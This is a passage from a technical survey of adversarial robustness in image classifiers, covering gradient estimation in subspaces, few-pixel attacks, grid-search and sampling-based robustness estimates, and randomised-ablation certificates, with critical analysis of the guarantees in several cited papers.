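A low dimension does not by itself save queries. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, studied attacks that see only the predicted label. Such an attack starts from an image on the boundary between two classes, adds small random changes, and records which side of the boundary each altered image falls on. Adding up the changes, with a plus or minus sign for the side, gives an estimate of the gradient. With B queries in an m-dimensional subspace, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

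cρ√(B/m),

where ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace and c is between 2/π and 1. A similarity of 1 would mean a perfect estimate. For 100 queries on a whole ImageNet image, it is only about 0.02.

In a random subspace ρ is about √(m/d), so the dimension m cancels out and the similarity is c√(B/d), the same as for the whole image. The benefit of a smaller search is offset by the loss of gradient. Li and colleagues therefore chose subspaces that contain more of the gradient. One consists of coarse patterns enlarged to the size of the image, another of low frequencies, and a third of the main directions among the gradients of other models. With a sixteenth of the image's dimensions, these subspaces contained about half of the gradient's length, whereas a random subspace would contain a quarter. By the formula this doubles the similarity to about 0.04, although Li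 and colleagues report about 0.06.

Dohmatob and colleagues turned this idea into a bound that covers both random and chosen subspaces. They consider a two-class classifier that uses the sign of a function f to separate the classes, and images for which f is positive. The fooling rate of a subspace is the share of these images that can be moved to the other class by a change within the subspace of Euclidean length at most ε. Two quantities determine the bound. The first is f(x) divided by the length of f's gradient at x, which estimates the distance to the boundary. The second is the alignment α, the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace.

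For a linear classifier, the fooling rate is exactly the share of images whose estimated distance is at most αε. For a curved one, the proof follows the attacker along the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. Let p be the length of that part, and let L limit how fast the gradient can change from one image to another. After a step of length s,

f ≤ f(x) − ps + Ls²/2.

The middle term is the progress that a linear classifier would allow, and the last is the most that curvature can reduce it. If f(x) is smaller than p²/(2L), the right-hand side reaches zero at some s no greater than 2f(x)/p, so curvature can at most double the distance the attacker has to travel. The guaranteed fooling rate is the share of images whose estimated distance is at most αε/2, minus the shares with poor alignment and with weak gradients. This guarantee holds as long as ε is not too large relative to α,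 the gradient and L.

For a random subspace, α can be set to √(m/d) − t, and the share of poorly aligned cases is then at most 2e^(−t²d/2). With d = 3,072, m = 48 and t = 0.05, α is 0.075 and that share is at most 4.3%. For a linear classifier, if the attacker can make changes of length 2 and 60% of the images have an estimated distance of at most 0.15, the average fooling rate is at least 55.7%.

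A chosen subspace can do far better if the gradients of different images point in similar directions. Dohmatob and colleagues build the subspace from the main directions among the gradients, which are the top eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix. If the eigenvalues for m of these directions add up to 0.9, at least 87% of the images have half or more of their gradient's length in that subspace. This helps explain universal perturbations, in which one direction fools a network on many images.

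The lower bound guarantees only a minimum fooling rate. The true rate may be much higher, so a low value does not show that the network is robust. Dohmatob and colleagues also proved an upper bound, but only when f is convex, which neural networks generally are not. They proved that the conditions for the lower bound hold for some networks with random weights and for two-layer networks that training has barely changed, but they did not prove this for fully trained networks. They also tested trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including one with adversarial training, and the attacks always fooled at least the predicted share of images. These predictions are estimates rather than proven bounds, because they assume that the networks' gradients are constant.

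### Subspaces with the same dimension can differ greatly

The number of dimensions is an even weaker guide when the attacker changes meaningful features of an image. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generative models to alter attributes of a face, such as the shape of the nose, until a gender classifier failed. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on unaltered faces. On 500 test images, its accuracy under attack was as follows:

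| Attributes the attacker could change | Generative model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader Network | 52.0% |
| Age | Fader Network | 35.0% |
| Nose shape | Fader Network | 14.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader Network | 1.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% |

Within each model, attacks that used more attributes were stronger. This did not hold across models, since an attack using one attribute in a Fader Network was far stronger than one using five in AttGAN. These attributes are not directions in pixel space, so the linear law does not strictly apply. In a separate test on artificial images of 100 values each, the attacker added a change from a linear subspace, and accuracy fell steadily as the dimension of the subspace rose.

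*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) compares linear subspaces of equal dimension on the same network. For each image, Johnson and Rim compute a small set of sensitive directions from the network's weights and its neurons' outputs. Their method uses the fact that, for a given image, applying ReLU to a whole layer has the same effect as removing one direction from the layer's values. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4, −3) into (3, 0, 0). The difference lies along (0, −0.8, −0.6), and removing the component in that direction gives the same result. They carry each such direction back through the earlier weights to the image, which gives one direction in pixel space per ReLU layer. Their MNIST network has seven ReLU layers once its pooling steps are rewritten as ReLUs, so each image gets a 7-dimensional subspace of the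 784-dimensional pixel space.

They first attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and allowed changes of up to 10% of each image's Euclidean length. This succeeded on 28.01% of the images. When they removed each change's component in the seven-dimensional subspace, the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they removed the component in a random seven-dimensional subspace instead, it fell only to 25.42%, the median of five trials that ranged from 25.34% to 25.45%.

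A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.9% of a change's squared length, so removing it should make little difference. But removing the identified subspace, which has the same dimension, made two thirds of the successful changes fail. The scaling law would predict the same strength for both subspaces.

Johnson and Rim did not search for new changes outside the identified subspace, so an attacker who avoids it may still find changes that work in the other 777 dimensions. The seven directions were also weak individually. A step along one of them, with the same length limit as AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points. Steps up to three times as long succeeded on 7.79% of the images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The experiment used one network on MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the result carries over to larger images.

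### What the law misses in few-pixel attacks

A few-pixel attacker can choose the best pixels. For a linear classifier, the best attack on t values of a grey image is easy to compute. The most a value can lower the margin is its absolute gradient entry times the distance to its legal limit in the direction that lowers the margin. The attacker ranks the values by this product and changes the top t. In the example with four values, the best pair lowers the margin by 0.35 and an average pair by 0.25. This advantage grows as the gradient becomes more uneven. If all the non-zero entries lie in t values, changing the others would not lower the margin further.

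Attack results from 2019 show that the law can greatly underestimate an attacker's success rate. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch changed a median of 7 pixels on MNIST, so 7 pixels were enough to fool the network on nearly half of the images. Under the law for the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker who can move 7 random pixels out of 784 across their full range is as strong as one who can move every pixel by 7/784, or about 0.009. On Johnson and Rim's MNIST network, AutoAttack with a slightly larger limit of 0.010 lowered accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. Under the law, the success rate should therefore be below 1%, but CornerSearch reached nearly 50%.

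To fool half of the images, AutoAttack needed a limit between 0.075 and 0.1 per pixel, eight to eleven times the value from the law. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The choice of pixels can explain part of it. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution, the 7 largest out of 784 would be about 3.7 times the average size. That would raise the equivalent limit to about 0.033, where AutoAttack still fooled fewer than one image in ten. A gradient with a few much larger entries would explain more of the gap.

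On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch needed a median of 2 pixels, or 6 of the image's 3,072 values. By the law, this attacker is as strong as one who can change every value by 1/512, which is half a grey level and too small a change for a standard image file to store.

The assumption of linearity is also less reliable for large changes. Fawzi and colleagues derived their square-root rule for the shortest fooling changes, which are usually small, but a few-pixel attack can change a pixel enough to switch many neurons on or off. A pixel with a steep gradient may then stop having any effect after a small change, and one with a zero gradient may begin to matter, as in the small ReLU network described earlier. Even ranking pixels by their exact gradients can therefore miss the best ones to attack.

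For a linear classifier, changing the best t values lowers the margin at least as much as changing an average random set of t values. If the law gives a high success rate for random pixels, a few-pixel attacker should do at least as well, as long as the network is close to linear. A low success rate under the law is no assurance against a few-pixel attacker, because the law describes an attacker who cannot choose which pixels to change.

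## Estimates from grids and random samples, 2018 to 2025

The scaling law predicts an attacker's average success from gradients. A more direct approach is to run the network on many altered images, chosen from a regular grid or at random, and draw a conclusion about the untested ones. A grid can support a proof about every image in a subspace, but only if the network's output cannot change too quickly between grid points. Random samples don't need this condition, but they only measure how common failures are.

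### The error of a grid search

Suppose that k grey pixels are free and all others keep their values. Divide the range of each free pixel into intervals of length h and test the midpoints. With h = 0.25, each pixel takes the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Every image in the subspace then differs from some grid image by at most h/2 in each free pixel, so the Euclidean distance between the two is at most

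√(k(h/2)²) = h√k/2.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change. If an image moves by a distance s, the margin changes by at most Ls. The lowest margin in the whole subspace is therefore at most

Lh√k/2

below the lowest margin on the grid. If the lowest grid margin is larger than this error, the prediction holds on the entire subspace, including all the images between grid points.

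The harder version of the small ReLU network from the section on linear bounds illustrates this. Its margin is p + 0.4 − max(0, p + q − 1), which linear bound propagation could not prove positive. The margin has Lipschitz constant 1, because its gradient is (1, 0) where the ReLU is off and (0, −1) where it is on. The original image, with p = q = 0.5, has a margin of 0.9, and no image in the box is more than 0.71 away. Testing that one image therefore proves that the margin is at least 0.19 throughout the box.

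Real networks have larger Lipschitz constants and need finer grids. To keep the error below E, each pixel must take at least L√k/(2E) values, and the grid contains that number to the power k. For L = 10 and E = 0.1 the counts are:

| Free pixels (k) | Values per pixel | Images per set of pixels | Images for all sets of k pixels on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 39,200 |
| 2 | 71 | 5,041 | 1.5 billion |
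| 3 | 87 | about 660,000 | 53 trillion |
| 4 | 100 | 100 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 112 | about 18 billion | 4 × 10²² |

A single colour pixel holds three values, so it already needs the 660,000 images in the row for k = 3.

The Lipschitz constant is also raised to the power k. If the best available limit on L is 20 instead of 10, the grid for five pixels becomes 32 times as large. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a safe limit easily, but it is often far too high. For ten layers that can each at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no real change to an image grows that much. With L = 1,024, a grid for one pixel would need 5,120 values. An ordinary image file stores only 256 grey levels, so testing every level would take fewer tests and leave no error.

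### How L0-TRE works

In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied grid search to few-pixel attacks with a tool called L0-TRE, which they call DeepTRE in the version presented at the IJCAI conference in 2019. For each image, the tool estimates the maximum safe radius, which is the largest number of pixels that an attacker can change in any way without changing the prediction. If the safe radius is 2, no change to two pixels alters the prediction, but some change to three does.

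The tool works with the network's confidence in each class. Confidences are scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Starting with a budget of t = 1, it goes through these steps:

1. It lists every set of t pixels, each of which defines a subspace.
2. It places a grid on each subspace. With a spacing of h, each pixel takes 1/h values.
3. It runs the network on all the grid images in one large batch and finds the lowest confidence in the predicted class for each subspace. The drop from the original confidence is the subspace sensitivity. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.6.
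4. It takes the most sensitive subspace and checks the label of the image with the lowest confidence. If the label is unchanged, the tool raises the lower bound on the safe radius to t. If the label has changed, the safe radius is t − 1 and the search for this image is over.
5. For the upper bound, it applies the change found in the most sensitive subspace, adds the change from the next most sensitive one, and continues until the label changes. It then undoes every change that turns out to be unnecessary and counts the pixels that still differ.

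The tool then repeats the steps with a budget one pixel larger. A user can stop it at any time and get an estimate. If the lower bound is l and the upper bound is u, the estimate is the midpoint (l + u)/2, with an error radius of (u − l)/2. For example, bounds of 1 and 27 give an estimate of 14 with an error radius of 13.

These bounds come from one of the hardest images that Ruan and colleagues tested. After the step with t = 2, the gap between the bounds had shrunk from 26 pixels to 1. The paper calls this gap the radius, but 26 is the full distance between 1 and 27.

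Ruan and colleagues average the safe radius over a set of test images and call the result global robustness. Two networks with the same average can differ in robust accuracy. If every image has a safe radius of 2, an attacker who may change one pixel cannot change any of the network's predictions. If half of the images have a radius of 0 and the other half a radius of 4, the average is still 2, but the attacker can change half of the predictions.

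### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ruan and colleagues give their fullest results for a small network that classifies MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They ran the tool on 5,300 images with budgets of up to three pixels. The estimate of global robustness was 1.97 after the step with t = 1 and 2.1 at the end, a difference of less than 7%. The first step took less than 0.1 seconds per image. For a larger network and full-size digits, they tested 2,400 images, stopped at t = 2 and reported close bounds for most images.

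They also used the upper bound as an attack on 1,000 test images per dataset, stopping after t = 1. On CIFAR-10 it changed 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the five other methods they tried. On MNIST it changed fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack and ran 18 times as fast. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the median of 2 that Croce and Hein later reported for CornerSearch, although the networks were different and 2.62 is a mean. It may also overstate the number of pixels changed, because the formal definition counts changed values, while the text refers to pixels.

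Ruan and colleagues also compared seven MNIST networks with different architectures. The most accurate one, at 99.41%, was less robust than two simpler networks with accuracies of 97.75% and 98.38%. Adding a convolutional layer to one design made it much less robust. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, and the results support this. The evidence about particular layers is weaker because they tested only one trained network of each design.

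For ImageNet, they ran the step with t = 1 on five well-known networks, using a single photograph. Robustness ranged from 2 pixels for AlexNet to 15 for VGG-16. At t = 1 the lower bound cannot exceed one pixel, so the figure for VGG-16 depends almost entirely on how well the attack in the last step worked. They also found that the deeper of two similar networks was less robust, but one photograph cannot establish a general pattern.

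### What the guarantee requires

According to Ruan and colleagues, the lower bound is a guarantee. If the tool reports a lower bound of 2, no change to one or two pixels should alter the prediction. They prove that if the network has a Lipschitz constant K, the error of grid search is at most K times the largest distance from a grid point. For Euclidean distance, this is the formula derived above.

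The proof of the lower bound does not use this theorem. It assumes that the lowest confidence on the grid is the lowest in the whole subspace, and the tool does not subtract the grid error before raising the bound. The lower bound is therefore guaranteed only if no image between the grid points has a lower confidence than the lowest on the grid.

The error can be very large at the spacings used in the tests. The main MNIST tests used a spacing of 0.25, so each pixel took only four values, and at t = 2 the error can reach 0.18 times the Lipschitz constant. A confidence can fall by at most 1, so the theorem rules out nothing once the constant exceeds about 5.7. The attack tests used a spacing of 0.5, so at t = 1 the theorem rules out nothing once the constant exceeds 4. If the constant were 10, limiting the error to 0.1 at t = 2 would take about 315 times as many images as a spacing of 0.25.

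The check in step 4 has another flaw, which a finer grid would not remove. The tool checks only the image with the lowest confidence in the predicted class. With more than two classes, this image may keep its label while another image's label changes. For example, one altered digit might have a confidence of 0.40 for "three" and less than 0.10 for every other digit, so the network still predicts "three". Another might have 0.45 for "three" and 0.55 for "eight". The tool would check the first image, find its label unchanged and raise the lower bound, even though the second image is misclassified. Checking the label of every grid image would fix this with almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed all the confidences.

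The upper bounds don't depend on the grid error, since each one comes with an altered image that the network misclassifies. Ruan and colleagues also give a proof that the upper bound never rises from one step to the next, but it assumes that a larger drop in confidence leads to a misclassified image with the same number of changed pixels or fewer, which may not be true. A user can ensure that the bound never rises by keeping the smallest one found so far.

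The lower bounds are best read as the results of a thorough but unsuccessful attack. In a test with four values per pixel, a lower bound of 2 means that the tool found no successful change among those it checked. An exact test for one pixel would have been feasible, requiring about 200,000 images compared with 3,136 for the grid. An exact test for two pixels would require about 20 billion images.

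### NP-hardness and the cost of convergence

Ruan and colleagues also prove that their bounds eventually meet, though in the worst case only when the budget reaches the number of pixels in the image. Each additional pixel greatly increases the computation per step. With a spacing of 0.25, an MNIST image requires 4.9 million grid images at t = 2, 5.1 billion at t = 3 and about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at t = 5, which explains why they stopped at t = 2 for full-size digits. For digits of 14 by 14 pixels, t = 3 required only 79 million grid images.

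They state that computing the maximum safe radius is NP-hard. As a proof, they count the images that a grid search would have to test for all budgets up to the full n pixels, which is (1 + 1/h)ⁿ, or about 10⁵⁴⁸ for MNIST with a spacing of h = 0.25. The count shows that grid search is slow in the worst case, but other methods might be faster. A proof of NP-hardness has to show that a fast method for finding the safe radius would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

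The statement itself is correct for ReLU networks. If the attacker may change every pixel, verification means deciding whether the network gives all possible images the same label, which is NP-hard. Quick estimates are still possible, because the step with t = 1 takes time proportional only to the number of pixels and the time needed to run the network, but it may leave a wide gap between the bounds.

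### Adaptive search and exact computation

A grid places points as densely where the margin is high as where it is close to zero. DeepGO, a 2018 verifier that Ruan and colleagues describe as based on global optimisation, instead uses the Lipschitz constant to decide where to test next. This technique is called nested Lipschitz optimisation.

Take one free pixel, and let f(a) and f(b) be the margins at two of its values, a and b. Between these values, the margin cannot fall faster than L per unit of change from either side, so it is at least

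(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

The search computes this bound for every interval between tested values, then tests a value in the interval with the lowest bound. It stops when the lowest bound is close enough to the lowest margin found. In the small ReLU network with q fixed at 0.5, the margin is 0.4 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1. The bound is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, so two tests are enough to prove that the margin is positive for every value of p.

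With two free pixels, an outer search tries values of p, and for each one an inner search finds the lowest margin over all values of q. This lowest margin changes with p no faster than L, so the same bound works for the outer search. Five pixels need five nested searches. If each takes 20 tests, the total is 3.2 million for one set of pixels, compared with 18 billion for the grid. The saving depends on the network, and disappears if the margin is nearly flat, because every interval then has almost the same bound. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The result is a proof only if L is a true upper limit on the slope, and an estimate from the steepest slope seen so far may be too low.

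Sotoudeh and Thakur showed in 2019 how to compute a network's output exactly along lines and planes, without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. The method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a line, the input to each first-layer neuron is linear, so it changes sign at most once. Cutting the line at these sign changes gives segments on which the first layer's output is linear. Repeating this for each later layer gives segments on which all the scores are linear, so the lowest margin on each segment is at one of its ends.

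In the small network with p fixed at 0.5, the ReLU's input is q − 0.5, which crosses zero at q = 0.5. The margins at q = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, so the lowest margin on the line is exactly 0.4.

When one grey pixel varies, the altered images form a line, so checking 784 lines settles the one-pixel case for an MNIST image. When two grey pixels vary, the images form a plane, which the network divides into polygons, and the lowest margin is at a corner of one of them. Settling the two-pixel case takes 306,936 planes. A single colour pixel has three dimensions, so its altered images don't fit in a plane. The number of pieces into which the network divides a line or plane can also grow quickly with the network's depth. Exact verifiers for larger pixel budgets, developed from 2023 on, group pixel sets into larger ones so that there are fewer to check.

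### How many random samples are enough

Suppose that a tester draws N altered images independently from a fixed distribution, and that the network classifies all of them correctly. Let P be the probability that it misclassifies a random image from this distribution. The chance of N correct results in a row is

(1 − P)ᴺ.

If a classifier fails on a random perturbation with probability P, the chance that it classifies N independent samples correctly is (1 − P)^N. If this chance is at most 5% for some value of P, the tester can rule out that value and all higher ones with 95% confidence. This requires N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − P), or about 3/P when P is small. It takes 299 correct results without a failure to show that the failure probability is below 1%, 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

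The number of free pixels doesn't appear in this formula, so a tester can study changes to 100,000 pixels with the same number of samples as changes to one. The formula also holds for any network and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. But a network with a low failure probability may still misclassify some images, and an attacker needs only one of them.

Failures also tend to become rarer among random images as the number of free pixels grows. For example, suppose the network fails exactly when all k free pixels have values in the top tenth of their range. A uniform random draw meets this condition with probability 10⁻ᵏ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 samples for k = 1, 2,995 for k = 3 and about 300,000 for k = 5.

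These numbers apply only if the tester already knows which five pixels matter. If an attack works on only one set of five pixels in an MNIST image, and the tester draws a new random set each time, the tester needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ images. Testing them at a million images per second would take about 23,000 years.

An attacker could find the same failure much more easily. Setting each of the five known pixels to black or white gives 32 images, and the classifier fails on the one with five white pixels. CornerSearch tests extreme values for this reason. Random search can also miss many failures. In the one-pixel experiments of Su and colleagues, differential evolution fooled VGG16 on about four times as many Kaggle images as random changes did.

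*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from probabilistic robustness. A network is adversarially robust at an image if no allowed change causes a misclassification. It is probabilistically robust if the share of allowed changes that cause one is at most some tolerance κ. The paper defines both properties for changes of limited size, but the same distinction applies to changes to a limited number of pixels. Mu and Lim estimate that an MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ allowed changes. With a tolerance of 1%, a network could misclassify 10¹⁹⁸ of the resulting images and still count as probabilistically robust.

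The same problem arises with one-pixel attacks. An MNIST image has 199,920 possible one-pixel changes, so a tolerance of 0.1% allows up to 199 of them to succeed. An attacker who can try every change would find the ones that succeed.

Mu and Lim also object that probabilistic robustness is hard to interpret. A finite sample cannot confirm with certainty that the share of failures is below κ, so a tester must also choose a permitted error rate α for the test. The result is a statement about the probability of a probability, and someone has to justify both κ and α. Mu and Lim propose a different measure based on hypothesis tests, which they call tower robustness. It also describes the probability of failure and does not rule out individual failures.

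For random faults, the failure probability is the right measure. If a sensor's defective pixels have random positions and values, a tester can estimate how often the classifier will fail by sampling from the same distribution. Randomised certificates also rely on random samples and can cover every allowed change, but only for a modified classifier that averages over many altered copies of an image.

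### Darkening thousands of pixels in segmentation networks

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, used sampling to study changes to tens of thousands of pixels. They tested segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. Altering an image can therefore change the labels of some pixels but not others.

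For each image, they chose pixels at random from those with a brightness above 150 out of 255 in every channel. They then let each channel of these pixels vary independently between partial darkening and black. The number of darkened pixels varied between experiments, for example from 1% to 6% of the image. In the street scenes, 6% is 41,472 pixels, or 124,416 values. The set of pixels stays the same for all samples of an image, so this is a fixed subspace and not a few-pixel attack.

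Testing each output pixel separately would take too many samples. A street scene has 691,200 pixels. If the pixels' error probabilities must add up to less than 0.1%, each one can be only about 1.4 in a billion, and confirming that would take about two billion samples, all correct. Hashemi and colleagues instead give each sample a single score that covers the whole output.

They draw 4,000 random darkenings and record the class scores that the network computes for every pixel. They then compress these outputs to fewer dimensions and form the convex hull of the compressed outputs. For any new sample, a step called the clipping block finds the point in the hull closest to the network's output, and the difference between the two is the error for that sample. The sample's score is the largest error over all output values, after dividing each error by a typical size for that value.

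They then draw 8,000 more samples and take the second-largest score as a threshold, which is meant to be high enough that at most 0.1% of random darkenings exceed it. This applies conformal inference, a method that uses ranked samples to predict the range of future ones. The threshold is too low only if at most one of the 8,000 samples scores in the top 0.1% of all random darkenings. On average eight do, and the chance of one or none is about 0.3%.

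Widening the hull by the threshold gives an interval for every class score at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score for its original class is above the highest possible score for every other class. It counts as non-robust if another class always has the highest score, and as unknown if the intervals overlap. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random darkenings leave the labels of all robust pixels in the image unchanged at the same time. The confidence applies to each image separately, so across 200 test images the guarantee may fail for 0.6 images on average.

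They used 200 test images from each dataset. The average run times were:

| Images | Size in pixels | Pixels darkened at 6% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 15,726 | 5.6 minutes |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 304 × 304 | 5,544 | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 720 × 960 | 41,472 | 18.3 minutes |

The time depended mostly on the number of samples and how long the network took to process an image. The number of darkened pixels had little effect, as expected from the formula for random samples. Two tools that give deterministic proofs, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on the same networks and hardware.

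For one street scene with about 41,000 darkened pixels, Hashemi and colleagues checked the computed intervals against a million new samples. About three fell outside the intervals, while the guarantee allows a thousand. In total, the observed ranges were 53% as wide as the computed intervals. The method is therefore conservative for random darkenings, and some of the pixels it marks as unknown may be stable under them.

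Random sampling reveals very little about the worst darkening, and less as the number of pixels grows. Suppose that a pixel's margin depends linearly and equally strongly on k values, each drawn uniformly from its range. Random draws largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of the margin grows with √k, while the worst case grows with k. The worst case therefore lies √(3k) standard deviations from the average, which is about 4 for five values and 611 for the 124,416 values in the street scene. No feasible number of uniform samples would come close to the worst case for the street scene, but an attacker who knows the gradient could compute it directly.

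The same difference affects a comparison with two methods based on randomised smoothing, one kind of randomised certificate. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with small changes to the whole image, the smoothing methods left 5% to 39% of the pixels uncertified, depending on the method and settings. Conformal inference left less than 0.08% uncertified in every setting. But the smoothing guarantee covers every change up to a given Euclidean length, while the conformal guarantee covers only random changes from the same set. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest extending their guarantee to less favourable distributions.

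The images in this test have about 6.3 million values. By the square-root law for random subspaces, the gradient's component along a random direction is only about 1/2,500 of the gradient's length. In a nearly linear network, the most harmful change of a given length therefore moves the margin about 2,500 times as far as a typical random one.

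## Certificates from classifiers that see only some pixels, 2019 to 2024

Randomised smoothing runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most frequent class. Many smoothing methods add noise to every pixel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapted the idea to few-pixel attacks with randomised ablation, which hides most of the pixels in each copy.

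### How randomised ablation works

Each copy of the image shows k randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. A network called the base classifier assigns each copy a class, which counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. With k = 45 on MNIST, a copy shows less than 6% of the image, so Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on such copies rather than on whole images.

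The input must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi represent each pixel of a greyscale image by two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s. A black pixel becomes (0, 1), a white one (1, 0) and a hidden one (0, 0). Filling the hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images worked almost as well, because few real pixels have exactly that shade.

An attacker who changes a few pixels can change the votes only on copies that show at least one of those pixels, because the other copies stay the same.

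### Deriving the certificate

Let d be the number of pixels in the image. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k visible pixels, where C is the binomial coefficient, and C(d − t, k) of them avoid t given pixels. The chance that a copy shows at least one of t changed pixels is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − t, k)/C(d, k).

Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns the top class to a random copy of the original image. In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed pixel used to vote for the top class and now votes for another one, so p falls by Δ. A class with more than half of the votes always wins, so the prediction is safe if

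p − Δ > 1/2.

For an MNIST image with d = 784, k = 45 and t = 8, the fraction is the product of eight factors, (739/784)(738/783)…(732/777), or about 0.62. Δ is therefore about 0.38, so the top class needs a probability above 0.88. This calculation covers all 3.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of eight pixels, because Δ does not depend on which eight pixels change or on their new values.

The voting rule limits t. With k = 45, certifying eleven changed pixels requires a probability above 0.98. Certifying twelve is impossible even with a unanimous vote, because Δ is 0.51. When k is much smaller than d, the rule can certify at most about 0.69 d/k changed pixels. Showing fewer pixels raises this limit but makes the base classifier less accurate.

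Levine and Feizi also give a rule that compares the top class with its closest rival. An attack can change each class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if the gap between the two is more than 2Δ. In the example, a top class with 80% of the votes and a rival with 2% would pass this test, because the gap of 78 percentage points is more than the 76 needed, but would fail the simpler rule, which requires 88%. However, the new rule requires estimating the probabilities of all the classes at once, which can increase the sampling error.

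### How many copies are enough

An MNIST image has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible copies with 45 visible pixels, too many to compute p exactly. Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its probability. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the estimate, because a class may lead partly by luck.

They use the 10,000 votes to compute a lower bound on p that is correct with 95% confidence. To certify eight pixels, this bound must exceed 0.878, which takes about 8,840 votes for the leading class. When they repeated the certification on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median number of certified pixels stayed the same.

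The confidence level refers to the random choice of visible pixels. If the lower bound is correct, no change within the budget can alter the result of the full vote. The sampling tests in the previous section only estimated how often random changes cause a failure.

In use, the classifier also estimates the full vote from a sample of copies. It abstains when the leading classes are too close to separate, which happened for 0.45% of the MNIST test images at k = 45. An attack within the certified budget could still cause an abstention or, with a small probability, a wrong answer due to sampling error.

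### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi summarised robustness by the median certificate, the largest number of pixels an attacker can change while the classifier remains provably correct on at least half of the test images. An image counts as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong without an attack. For ImageNet, they used 400 random images.

| Dataset | Visible pixels (k) | Accuracy | Median certificate |
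|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 | 93.1% | 5 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

Ordinary networks reach accuracies of about 99.1% on MNIST, 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet. Randomised ablation, at the setting with the best certificate, lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and 15 on the other two datasets. Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With only 75 pixels visible in each image, the base classifier was 99.3% accurate on training images but only 74.1% accurate on new ones, even though it was never trained on a whole image.

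The median for ImageNet is low partly because the classifier misclassifies many images. Among the images it certifies for the correct class, the median at k = 1,000 is 33 pixels, and the formula allows at most 34. That is 0.07% of the image, whereas 8 pixels make up 1% of an MNIST image.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier with a black-box method called the Pointwise attack. On 275 images, the attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. They counted abstentions as successful attacks.

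Lee and colleagues' earlier smoothing method for few-pixel attacks replaces pixels with random values instead of hiding them. Its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. The copies don't show which pixels are original, so each one gives the base classifier less information. Levine and Feizi calculated the difference for images of ImageNet size with uniformly random pixel values. A copy carries about 116,000 bits when the replaced pixels are hidden and about 51,000 when they are random, even though slightly more pixels are original in the second case.

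The main drawback is computation time, since every prediction requires thousands of runs of the network. According to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022), certifying one ImageNet photograph with randomised ablation took 16 seconds on four graphics processors. Computation time remains an obstacle for smoothing in general. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up on ordinary hardware, but its guarantee applies to changes of limited Euclidean length, not to changes in a limited number of pixels.

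### Certificates for several labels

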